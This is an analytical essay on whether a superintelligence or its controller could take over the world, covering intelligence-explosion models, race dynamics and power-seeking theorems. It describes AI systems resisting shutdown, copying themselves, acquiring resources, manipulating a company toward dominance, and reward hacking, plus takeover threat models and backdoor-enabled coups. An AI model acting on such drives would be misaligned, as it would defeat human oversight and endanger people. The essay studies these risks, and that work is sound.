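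The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 8*, he notes that Bostrom attributes humanity's power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, though a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

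Davis's objection is a good one against arguing directly from intelligence to power. It is weaker against the argument from superpowers, because Bostrom defines these by what an AI could achieve against the rest of the world. An AI with all six would be powerful regardless of what the evolution of elephants suggests about intelligence and power. Answering Davis would then require evidence that a superintelligence would acquire these superpowers.

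### The dominant state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for control by a state in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead of China.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

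Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. He adds that robot factories could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Even nuclear deterrents might fail if better sensors found every submarine and tiny drones sabotaged missiles on the ground.

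By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead at ten times the normal pace would amount to only two and a half years of progress, and armies with equipment two and a half years out of date often win. Progress would have to run at 80 times its normal speed to turn three months into a 20-year lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive for a different reason. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, which the leader could use for hacking or other attacks before it had re-equipped its army. This argument matters more for current policy than the Gulf War comparison does, because the experts in PolitiFact's fact-check put the American lead at a few months.

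The Gulf War also shows that coercing a country is different from governing it. The coalition forced Iraq out of Kuwait and then left, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years. When the United States took over Iraq in 2003, it defeated the army within weeks and then fought insurgents for years. Aschenbrenner answers that a dictator with superintelligence would have mass surveillance, near-perfect lie detection, and robotic soldiers and police programmed for perfect obedience, and so could remove nearly every historical threat to his rule. That may be right, but it is a much larger claim than battlefield superiority, and the Gulf War provides no evidence for it. Aschenbrenner also acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow things down.

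Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this account of what superintelligence could do, but oppose trying to get it first. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who confronted the Aztecs, though smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spanish. They say a country could gain a strategic monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and that its developers copy 10,000 times, which in theory would equal the labour of a million researchers. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

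But Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage such a project rather than wait to take orders from the winner. They also regard loss of control as "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed, so the state that won the race might lose power to its own machines. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could bring a monopoly on power, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about whether to race for it.

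### The system as winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect that no person or country would gain control of the world by building superintelligence. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would have goals that nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them, whichever country built it.

Yudkowsky had held a version of this view for years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier text of his on the intelligence explosion, in which he wrote that if an AI improved itself quickly enough, any strategy that relied on people noticing and restraining it would be too slow. He also wrote that the preferences of the first such AI could mostly determine the future of life from Earth.

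Like the argument for a dominant state, this position involves a lead, resources and victory over rivals, but the aim is the machine's own. It also depends less on authority over people. An AI might need people to obey it, or at least help it, while it relied on their power stations and factories, but it could do without human help once it had machines of its own. If it then killed everyone, it would still control the world, although it would govern no one.

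### The three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents easily and maintain a world order that no one can challenge. The "extinction doctrine" holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its power. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over some or most human work but leave sovereign states and the basic structure of the economy in place.

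The dominance and extinction doctrines agree on almost everything except whether the operators stay in charge. Evidence that AI research is speeding up, or that AI can design new weapons, therefore supports both equally. Only evidence about whether people can control very capable systems favours one over the other. An argument for a race based on how powerful superintelligence would be also supports part of Yudkowsky's case for the extinction doctrine.

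Supporters of the replacement doctrine reject an earlier step in the argument. They don't expect AI to let one actor prevail over all the others, often because they expect slower progress. They include optimists who foresee new jobs for everyone and pessimists who foresee almost none. On this view, a company could become extremely rich without governing anybody.

The taxonomy is a useful map of the arguments but a weak measure of opinion, because it rests on selected public statements and was written by staff of ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Some sources also fit more than one camp. Amadori and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* in support of both the dominance and extinction positions. They place Amodei's optimistic essay about curing diseases under replacement, but also quote him on how democracies might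 turn a lead in AI into a "durable advantage". They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way. The taxonomy also has no obvious place for someone who thinks superintelligence would be immensely powerful but expects several states to get it and hold one another in check.

"Dominance" can also mean two different outcomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI separately from takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and that person need not be a head of state. Amadori and colleagues describe the danger of "snap coups", in which a small group uses its control of the system to overthrow its own government. An engineer who had planted a hidden backdoor could do this, even in the country that won the race to superintelligence.

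### How likely is the whole argument?

An argument with five premises can be much weaker than any one of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that each premise has a probability of 0.8 and that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so someone could think each premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. If each premise had a probability of 0.9, the result would be about 0.59.

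The premises are probably not independent, though. A very fast intelligence explosion would give the leader a bigger lead and leave institutions less time to react and rivals less time to arm. Suppose fast and slow explosions are equally likely, and each premise has a probability of 0.95 in the fast case and 0.65 in the slow case, which still averages 0.8. All five then hold with a probability of about 0.77 in the fast case and 0.12 in the slow case. The average is about 0.44, a third higher than if the premises were independent.

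If the premises were always either all true or all false, their combined probability would be 0.8. But one premise could also make another less likely. A large lead might frighten rivals into attacking early, and an open bid for control might make the leader's own officials stop trusting it. In the extreme case, if exactly one premise always failed, each could still have a probability of 0.8, but their combined probability would be zero. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

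Multiplication also assumes there is only one way to reach the conclusion. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions at once, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. Real cases can mix the two. For example, a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage and stressed that they don't exclude one another. For instance, an AI that had slowly accumulated power might later find a way to make itself far more capable. His 2018 article added a case in which an AI never escapes. In this scenario, Google starts to follow the suggestions of an AI that advises it on strategy. The company becomes more powerful as a result, and the AI nudges it into increasingly questionable actions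 until Google is the dominant world power. Officially the AI only makes suggestions, but it has gained authority because nobody wants to risk their job by going against them.

Such an AI would need very few factories of its own, because it could use the company's, and an AI with an army of robots would need very little authority. If either authority or resources were enough, and the AI had an independent 0.8 chance of having each, its chance of having at least one would be 0.96. Multiplying that by 0.8 for each of the other three premises gives about 0.49 instead of 0.33. Two separate routes, each with a chance of 0.33, would together give about 0.55. That is probably too high, because most routes share some requirements, and if a shared requirement fails, all the routes that need it fail.

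Arguments for the lesser degrees of control need fewer premises. An actor with a dangerous capability can cause a catastrophe deliberately or by accident, without having to govern anyone afterwards or even survive. Someone who puts the chance of world control at 0.33 could consistently put the chance of a catastrophe much higher.

All these figures are conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they include every possible winner. If the total were 0.44 and the machine rather than its builder ended up in control in half of those cases, the builder's chance of controlling the world would be 0.22.

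## Whether one actor would be far enough ahead

Experts estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only a few months. A lead that short would put one actor far ahead of all its rivals combined only if AI sped up AI research so much that a few months made a large difference.

### The standard model of self-accelerating software

Most calculations about this process adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces growth. In the AI version, "software" means everything except the chips, such as algorithms and training methods. Software doubles when developers can get the same capability from half the computing power. The key quantity, r, is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

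Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The effect of r then follows in four steps:

1. Doubling the total research gives r doublings of software, so a single doubling of software requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling starts from that larger total, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did.
3. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much work each month.
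4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling requires about 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling requires about 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

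| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | About 27 years |

The value of r also determines whether a lead grows, holds or shrinks. Suppose two developers have the same chips and methods, but one automates its research four months before the other. When the second one starts, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient, in every row of the table. If r is 1.0, the ratio stays at 1.6. If r is 0.7, it shrinks to about 1.03 by the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, and the lead is practically worthless. If r is 1.2, the ratio grows to about 3.5 by the tenth doubling and 27 by the twentieth, so even an accelerating loop takes a while to turn a four-month lead into a very large one.

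### Estimates of r

The available estimates fall on both sides of 1. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared software progress with the number of research papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but very uncertain. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

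Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure, based on data about OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, which is probably about its share of research spending, puts r at about 0.96. At that value, each doubling would take 3% longer than the last. A small error in any of the inputs could move r above 1. Allowing for scarce computing power, however, would cut all of these estimates to about a third, well below 1.

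The data are poor, and their flaws don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and computers leaves out the academics whose work OpenAI used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would raise the estimate of r. The model may also exaggerate how much progress extra researchers would bring. It sets no limit on how many can usefully work at once, which implies that an unlimited number could produce unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. It also accounts only for the number of researchers, not for how clever they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model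 from 2019, would arguably change very little. They want experiments instead, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

Sceptics think the historical record counts against an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) may be one of the strongest sceptical pieces. Thorstad and others stress that good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

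The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Even when r is 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, and it arrives sooner only because the workforce has doubled. Agriculture never had that advantage, because a better variety of wheat can't do the research needed to breed the next one. The sceptics are right that machines being able to do research isn't enough to guarantee an explosion, as Good assumed it was. But judging whether one would happen requires knowing how quickly the number of AI researchers would grow, as well as how hard ideas are to find.

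Sceptics can also point to chess, where programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replies that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Other measures of AI have the same ambiguity, and nobody has shown which scale is the natural one.

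### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so r alone can't show whether progress is accelerating by itself today. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep the growth rate rising without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

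- **The return to research.** This corresponds to r. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year, so the estimate is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. With capability defined as the exponential of the index, this number is 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the amount by which one more index point increases research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

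The last number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point must add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is at most about 9% per point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold throughout that period would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people overestimate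 how much AI helps them and engineers' labour is only one part of research.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published the data needed to rule that out. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the figure is rising. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is good evidence that none was under way for most of the past two years, but only weak evidence about the past few months.

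Outsiders might not notice when an intelligence explosion began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed further improvements with how quickly progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one other. It finds that a system can start amplifying its own improvements before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can also be rapid without any amplification. A rival government that watched only benchmark scores could therefore miss the start of an explosion, or panic over ordinary good results.

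Forecasts vary as widely as the estimates. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the others, since such an AI might not build its successor any faster than people would.

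A self-sustaining loop might also produce a lead too narrow to give a developer control of the world. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. A developer could then be years ahead in mathematics and software but only slightly ahead in diplomacy or military planning.

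Such an acceleration could also stop early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

### Turning months into capability

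The usual way to convert a lead in time into a lead in capability is to use METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days for the period since 2024. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a four-month lead means that the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's can, and a twelve-month lead means tasks eight times as long.

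When progress is faster, a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage. Suppose automation makes the leader's research five times as fast, and its rival reaches the same stage four months later. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it would in twenty months at today's pace. At one doubling every four months, that is five doublings, or a factor of 32. Once the rival's research speeds up as well, the gap stops growing, but the rival remains four months behind at the new pace. If the rival can rent the leader's AI and use it for its own research, it may not have to wait the four months. To prevent this, the leader would have to give up some sales.

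A model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as capable. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures", which measures reliability. If models are equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, one with a one-hour horizon completes a one-hour task 50% of the time and an eight-hour task only 0.4% of the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon completes the one-hour task 92% of the time and the eight-hour task 50% of the time. The twelve-month lead would be overwhelming for someone who needed long tasks done without help, but modest for someone who could divide the work into short pieces and check each one.

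A system could have an infinite time horizon without being superintelligent, since that would mean only that it was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests. But METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours, and METR says it can't use them to estimate longer horizons.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the trend since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lead amounts to nearly 5 points. In the relation Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. Two rivals that were both four months behind could therefore, in principle, come close to catching up by pooling their computers for one large training run, if their algorithms were equally good.

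At today's pace, a lead of a few months does not put an actor ahead of all its rivals combined, though it could if the leader's algorithms were much better. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years American algorithms could give as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. On the Epoch index, a tenfold advantage equals about 15 points, or 13 months of progress, and a hundredfold advantage equals just over two years. Rivals could not easily close a gap of that size by pooling their computers.

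A leader can also use money to stay ahead. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop exists for individual companies. But it doesn't yet give the leading company a secure advantage, because AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money. A company that is behind can still outspend the leader if its investors believe it will catch up.

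### Explosive growth without a singularity

In the standard model, if r is above 1, the doublings come so quickly that software becomes infinitely good at a definite date. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, that would happen after about four and a half years. Nobody expects this literally, but as that date approaches, a small lead becomes a very large one. Ord argues that the model makes this happen too easily because it treats feedback as instantaneous.

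In practice, feedback comes in steps, because engineers or AI systems have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". A finite number of generations can produce only a finite improvement, however much each one improves on the last. Growth can therefore become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it, which requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

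Ord illustrates this with an old idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that researchers who are themselves AIs double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the speed would eventually double once a month, which is very fast but only exponential growth.

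Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but these changes soon stop helping unless the underlying model improves too. Training a new model from scratch with better methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the example with r at 1.2, the twentieth doubling would have to take only about 20 days. If training a new model still took months, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once.

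He therefore expects that any explosion might have several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over work from people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off near some limit. A rival four months behind the leader would lose ground during the acceleration. The ratio between the two would stay constant in the steady phase, and if both faced the same limit, the rival would catch up after the leader reached it. A lead would therefore be most valuable for a limited period, and a leader that wanted to make it permanent would have to act before that period ended.

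This is a strong objection to the idea that the leader would get far out of reach, but Ord doesn't think it makes the lead harmless. He warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also cautions that measurements over a short period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, since a process that looks slow now could speed up later. That applies to the 9% estimate as well. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably".

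### A decisive lead without an explosion

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a slow takeoff could still give someone a decisive lead. An example from Ord supports part of this, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and never accelerates it further. A one-year lead would then equal ten years of research at today's pace, and a four-month lead would equal more than three years. This could happen even if r is below 1, because the first large speed-up could come before diminishing returns set in.

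It is less clear whether a ten-year lead would be decisive. That is half the lower estimate of the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, and Iraq was much weaker than any of the states that might race for superintelligence. The lead would also be in AI research. Turning that research into better weapons means building and testing things, which may not go ten times as fast. And a speed-up that took several years would give rivals time to spend more, form alliances and copy the leader.

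### Espionage and imitation

A rival doesn't have to repeat the leader's research if it can steal the results. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who believe that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner warned that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms. It could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. With the weights of an automated researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and he thought it might even finish first if it took fewer precautions.

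The usual reply is that a stolen model goes out of date. Suppose a rival copies the leader's model and needs three months to get it working. At today's pace of research, the rival is then three months behind. If the leader's research runs five times as fast, the leader makes fifteen months of progress at today's pace in that time. A single theft therefore helps most before the speed-up begins, and after that a rival would need a steady supply of secrets. But if the stolen model can automate research, the rival's work speeds up too. If the rival has as many chips as the leader, it stays three months behind. To pull away, the leader would need better security or more computing power, as well as better AI.

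Rivals can also catch up legally. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it seemed far ahead of Google, but by Aschenbrenner's account Google was a very serious competitor a year and a half later. Published research helps everyone, and a leader that stopped publishing would still lose some secrets when employees changed jobs. But copying may become harder as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues note that some methods bring large gains only in very large training runs. A rival with fewer chips could therefore know exactly what the leader did and still be unable to match its results.

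A leader may also use up its lead voluntarily. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be well ahead partly so that it can pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, to make sure its systems are safe. A developer with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead after such a pause, but one with a four-month lead could not pause that long without falling behind.

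## Whether anything would aim at control

A lead gives control of the world only if someone uses it to take control, and the second of the five premises is that someone would. The superintelligent system might seek control for itself, whatever its makers intended. Or its principal, the person, company or state that directs it, might use the system to take control.

Philosophers have written far more about the first possibility, and sceptics mostly attack that one. But a machine with no ambitions could still work for a president who wanted control, so the sceptics' arguments, even if convincing, address only half of the premise.

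### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The argument that a machine would seek power on its own account rests on two theses, which Bostrom named in a 2012 article. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want to cure cancer or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and its intelligence wouldn't make the second goal seem silly to it. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely or that developers can't aim for good ones.

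Some writers hope that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes intelligent creatures reach the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute. A system could also recognise those insights and ignore them, as fraudsters usually know that fraud is wrong but commit it anyway.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a robot that plays chess. He said that unless its designers took precautions, the robot would copy itself onto other machines, acquire resources and resist being switched off, because all of these would help it play more and better chess. Bostrom argues that certain means help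 an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists the usual candidates as self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

None of this requires malice. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone running a hydroelectric project, who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it is in the way.

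Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for a machine takeover needs, is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The first claim is hard to deny, but we can infer very little from it alone about what a superintelligence would do.

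### The power-seeking theorem

Alex Turner, who judges some current models superintelligent in mathematics, set out with several colleagues to put the argument on a mathematical footing. A small example shows how the proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) works. An agent can shut down, which is one outcome, or it can stay on and then choose between outcomes A and B. It values the three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1, but nobody knows which value belongs to which outcome. There are six possibilities:

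| Value of shutdown | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. More generally, suppose that staying on keeps n outcomes open and that every outcome, including shutdown, is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Shutdown is then the favourite with probability 1/(n + 1), so the best policy avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases, which is 90% with nine outcomes and 99% with ninety-nine. The agent in this model stays on because its favourite outcome is probably one of those that staying on keeps open, not because it fears death.

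The published theorem is more general and holds for any set of probabilities over the agent's possible goals. If one choice leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, then of all the ways to reassign the rewards among the outcomes, at least as many favour the first choice as favour the second.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a position that leads to a single outcome has a power of 1/2, one with a choice of two has 2/3, and one with a choice of three has 3/4. Shutdown leaves an agent with the least power because it leaves no choice of outcome.

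The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows the best possible policy for its goal and knows how its surroundings will respond.
- Its goal is a fixed set of rewards attached to a finite number of states.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent might value it as much or as little as any other.
- No outcome has a special chance of being the favourite. In the general version, every reassignment of the rewards counts equally.

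Later work relaxes the first assumption, which no real system meets. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to many decision-makers that don't choose perfectly, provided changing their settings could redirect them towards other goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems, but only insofar as they optimise the reward developers trained them on. A system might instead learn habits that earned rewards in training without making the reward its goal.

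Even under these assumptions, power isn't always worth seeking. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be the best one. They call seeking power in such cases a detour. A traveller going to the coast by a direct road gains nothing by going first to a large railway junction, though she could reach many more places from there.

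### From staying on to taking over

An agent can avoid shutdown without taking over anything. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't support this conjecture. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, whether it wants to save whales or to rule. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

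Gallow found that even an agent with completely random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Offered an apple, a pear or a coin toss between them, an agent that prefers one fruit does best to take it. Gallow also found biases towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards keeping options open. But Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might close options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Random desires therefore give much less reason to expect a takeover than the usual list of convergent means suggests.

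Even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without protecting its goals from change, because once it has dropped a goal it no longer needs the means to it. An obvious reply is that an agent can foresee that a change of goal would ruin its current plans, and so has a reason to prevent the change now. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks the more basic questions of what it means for power to "promote" a goal and whether existing answers support the conclusions about danger.

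Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already raised five challenges to theorems of this kind. His most damaging objection in the 2026 paper is about counting. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had eight outcomes, compared with the two outside it in the example above, and all ten were equally likely to be the agent's favourite, entering Dreamland would be the best policy in 80% of cases, and the theorem would show that most agents prefer to count sheep.

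Defenders of the theorem can reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, so the eight states amount to one. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it abandons the method of counting states. If the number of states on each side doesn't show what an agent would prefer, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show much either. To recover the original conclusion, defenders have to assume something about what the goals are, for example that they concern the world outside the machine, where a sleeping agent can change very little. That assumption is reasonable for an agent built to do useful work, but the conclusion then applies only to goals that fit the assumption, rather than to nearly any goal.

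The theorem also leaves out training. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but a decent person doesn't have a 75% chance of committing one, because their upbringing has made the number of available crimes irrelevant to what they choose. Thorstad thinks training could do the same for an AI, even if both the training and the AI's capacity for moral learning were far from perfect.

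The answer then depends on how badly training might go wrong. Developers often reward a system for something close to what they want, and the system learns the substitute. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes, which put a bucket over its head so that it could see none. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and neglected the chests when there were many keys around. He accepts that such failures will continue but doubts that they would grow into indifference to human survival, because these agents were very simple and had little understanding of what people wanted. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

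A system might also want power but limit what it would do to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly comforting, since a state can dominate its neighbours while leaving them alive.

AI researchers remain divided. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The question covered systems at any level of intelligence, and a system can seek some power without seeking control of the world.

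### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In their view, natural selection gave people and other social animals this drive because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry, they argued, so they would have the drive only if someone gave it to them. LeCun is probably right that people who fear a power-hungry machine are partly imagining a human being.

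But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although it has no survival instinct and takes no pleasure in winning. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. The two therefore disagree less about evolution than about whether engineers can write safeguards that still work when the machine is much cleverer than they are.

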